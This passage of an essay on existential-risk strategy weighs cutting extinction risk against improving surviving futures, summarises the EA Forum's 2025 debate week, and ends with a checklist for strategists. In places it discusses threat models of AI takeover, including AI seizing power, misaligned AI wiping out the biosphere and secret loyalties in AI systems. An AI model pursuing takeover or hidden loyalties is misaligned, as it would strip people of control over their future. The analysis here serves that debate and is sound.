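Suppose careful successors would make the future worth 100, malign ones would make it worth −50, and the two are equally likely. Survival then has an expected value of 25. It would be worth 50 if the planner could cancel the bad futures, but she can't, and malign successors won't cancel their own plans. If malign successors were more than twice as likely as careful ones, survival would have negative expected value, however many options it left open.

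The same objection applies to postponing work on K. Early work on a flaw does the most good where successors are careless and would never fix it, since careful successors would fix it anyway. Suppose half of surviving worlds have careful successors, who make the future worth 100 whatever we do now, and the other half have careless ones, who leave it worth 10. Early work that doubled the value of the careless worlds would raise K from 55 to 60. At 80 per cent survival, this does as much good as cutting existential risk by about 7 percentage points. The work has to survive careless successors, though, so a charter they can discard would add nothing.

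The option may also expire if values and institutions become locked in. In the *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), the philosopher Andreas Mogensen asks whether the case for improving surviving futures depends on lock-in happening soon, since changes in values and institutions might otherwise not last. MacAskill replies that lock-in this century is quite a bit more likely than extinction. Mogensen's gut reaction is that extinction is at least as likely, but he says that a lot depends on what lock-in means and that he hasn't thought much about it.

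A planner can turn this disagreement into a rule for deciding what to postpone. Let h be the chance that a question is permanently settled before her successors get to it. Waiting is better only if later work would be more than 1 ÷ (1 − h) times as effective as work today. If h is 40 per cent, later work must be more than about 1.7 times as effective. If better knowledge and AI advice would make later work ten times as effective, she should wait unless h is above 90 per cent.

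Some questions may be settled very early. AI would need to be more capable to seize power on its own, starting with nothing, than to help someone who already commands an army seize it. The danger of a human takeover could therefore arrive before the danger of an AI takeover. The gap might be only a few months, because AI that could do a superpower's military work could probably also speed up AI research. But even a few months would be too long for a plan that deals with AI takeover first and coups afterwards.

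Option value is therefore a good reason to keep decisions open, which is different from minimising risk. The official in the running example can't defend the permanent authority by saying that wiser people will settle the remaining questions, because the authority leaves them nothing to decide.

### Whether rivals can agree on it

Governments that disagree about religion, democracy and how people should live all lose if everyone dies, so they could sign a treaty against catastrophe without settling those disagreements. A treaty about which future to build would be much harder to reach.

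One participant in Tremlett's symposium points out that this wider support makes preventing extinction more tractable and work on values more neglected. MacAskill agrees, and thinks the neglect matters more. He relies partly on the earlier estimate that Americans would pay over $1 trillion to avoid even a small risk of all dying. Tremlett doubts that the official value of a life can support this estimate, because the government designed it for far smaller trade-offs. Another participant adds that spending per life differs greatly between air transport and disease prevention. If people would pay much less than $1 trillion, work on survival may stay more neglected than MacAskill expects.

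Work on K can also look like a contest over who gets to rule. Tyler John, an AI researcher and grantmaker, describes trajectory changes as just long-term power grabs by people with certain values, though he calls this view cynical and oversimplified. A commenter in the *Discussion Thread* worries that if utilitarians win another 5 per cent of the universe for their own aims, everyone else has 5 per cent less, and that other groups might start to think the same way. This is a serious drawback of trying to win a larger share for one's own side, but it doesn't apply to measures that protect most groups at once, such as rules against secret loyalties in AI systems.

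The proxy is less neutral than it looks, however, because preventing a catastrophe usually gives some people the power to inspect, block or shut down what others are doing. A treaty that let one country run the only advanced AI project might cut the risk as much as a treaty under which rivals inspected each other, but it would also largely settle who governs the future. Rivals notice this, as the Chinese reaction to Amodei's pacing plan showed, and they can reject the plan that would reduce the risk most even if they also want to avoid catastrophe.

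A planner can account for this by multiplying each strategy's gain by the chance that people will adopt it. In the three-strategy example, spreading power gained twice as much as alignment research for someone who started at 20 per cent risk, so it stays ahead as long as it is more than half as likely to be adopted as alignment research. The chance of adoption depends more on the particular proposal than on whether it concerns P or K. Another participant in the symposium suggests that promoting democracy might appeal to more people than reducing risk from AI, though he says his team's initial research doesn't support this.

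### The Effective Altruism Forum's debate week

Tremlett's thread and symposium were part of a debate week that the EA Forum held on this choice from 17 to 23 March 2025, according to its *Existential Choices Debate Week* page. The question was whether the next talented person or willing funder would do more good by reducing the chance of "our" extinction or by improving the futures in which "we" survive. *Announcing*, the post that launched the event, explains that users placed their picture on a line from strong disagreement to strong agreement and could attach a comment.

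The organiser's summary, *Best of*, shows the final vote only as a picture, but votes also appear beside many of the comments. Of 84 people whose votes were counted from these, 54 disagreed that reducing extinction was better, 29 agreed, and one was exactly in the middle. Nearly half placed themselves closer to the middle than to either end.

Much of this apparent clear win for improving surviving futures comes from a definition. The organisers defined "we" as all Earth-originating intelligent life, so a world in which AI killed everyone and carried on by itself counted as survival. Most work against AI takeover therefore counted as improving the future. Cotton-Barratt disagreed strongly with the statement, yet he wrote that existential risk from AI "deserves most attention". William Kiely agreed fairly strongly, but he ignored the definition because he thought it departed too far from ordinary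 usage. Tremlett considered counting a takeover by AI without consciousness or moral value as extinction. Cotton-Barratt objected that people with different moral views would then disagree about what extinction was.

Participants also started from very different estimates of the risk. One put the chance of extinction in this broad sense well below 1 per cent this century. MacAskill put the chance of passing a point of no return at perhaps 1 to 5 per cent. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a moratorium on superintelligent AI, thought that without one, misaligned AI had about a 90 per cent chance of wiping out the biosphere. He also doubted that the AI would count as life or would matter morally.

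Those who favoured preventing extinction mostly did so because they thought it was more tractable. A participant, Buck, wrote that making good futures better was probably more important but much less tractable. Others argued that extinction is one of the few events whose long-term effects anyone can predict. One asked for examples of work from 20 years ago that was aimed specifically at the long-term future and still matters today. That is a good test, but work on preventing extinction has to pass a similar one. Another participant pointed out that a project has to lower the risk over the long term, not just now, and said she had seen few that seemed likely to.

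On the other side, the most common worry was that the future might contain more suffering than happiness, for example if people treated digital minds as they now treat livestock. Some also thought that improving the future was more neglected, since everyone has a reason to fear extinction but few people are working out how to reach a future worth having. But a post on the EA Forum page notes that people kept asking all week what anyone could do to improve the future.

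The vote is weak evidence of what most people think, or of who is right, because the voters chose to take part and belong to a community with some unusual opinions in common. *Propose a debate topic*, a later post by the organiser, makes this point and also advises people to pick statements that will divide the Forum, which is another reason not to read much into how evenly the vote split. People who comment may also differ from those who only vote, although the two groups' average votes were close in the Forum's 2024 debate on animal welfare, at 0.72 and 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1.

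The Forum user jackva thought the debate was a mistake because it could alienate possible allies for little practical benefit. He argued that few projects predictably favour either preventing extinction or improving the future, and that most work on existential risk does both. He is right about much of the work on AI safety, but a centralised project and rules for space settlement do affect the two goals differently, so a planner considering them has to choose which goal to prioritise.

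### A checklist for strategists

A strategist can go through these steps in order. The earlier ones need the fewest estimates.

| Step | Sign that the proxy is failing |
|---|---|
| 1. List the outcomes that count as catastrophes, and roughly how much value each would leave. | The ranking changes when a dictatorship or an AI takeover moves on or off the list. |
| 2. Ask what replaces each catastrophe that the strategy prevents. | AI takeover gives way to human takeover, or extinction gives way to a misaligned AI that spreads through space. |
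| 3. Ask how the strategy reduces risk, and whether the same mechanism changes K. | The strategy is safer because it removes rivals, rights or later choices. |
| 4. Divide the cut in risk by the new probability of survival to get the break-even loss of K, and compare it with a shrunken estimate of the actual loss. | The estimated loss is close to the break-even figure or above it. |
| 5. Look at the strategies with almost no effect on risk before dropping them. | Whole areas, such as preventing coups, get no money whatever they would do for K. |
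| 6. Ask which worlds the strategy saves and what dangers they face next. | Most of the cut comes in badly run worlds, or in worlds that will face the same risk again next century. |
| 7. Count the costs of delay, including deaths and other dangers. | The ranking always favours waiting another year. |
| 8. Name the people who could correct a mistake later, and the date by which they would have to act. | Nobody could reverse the decision, or those who could would have no wish to. |
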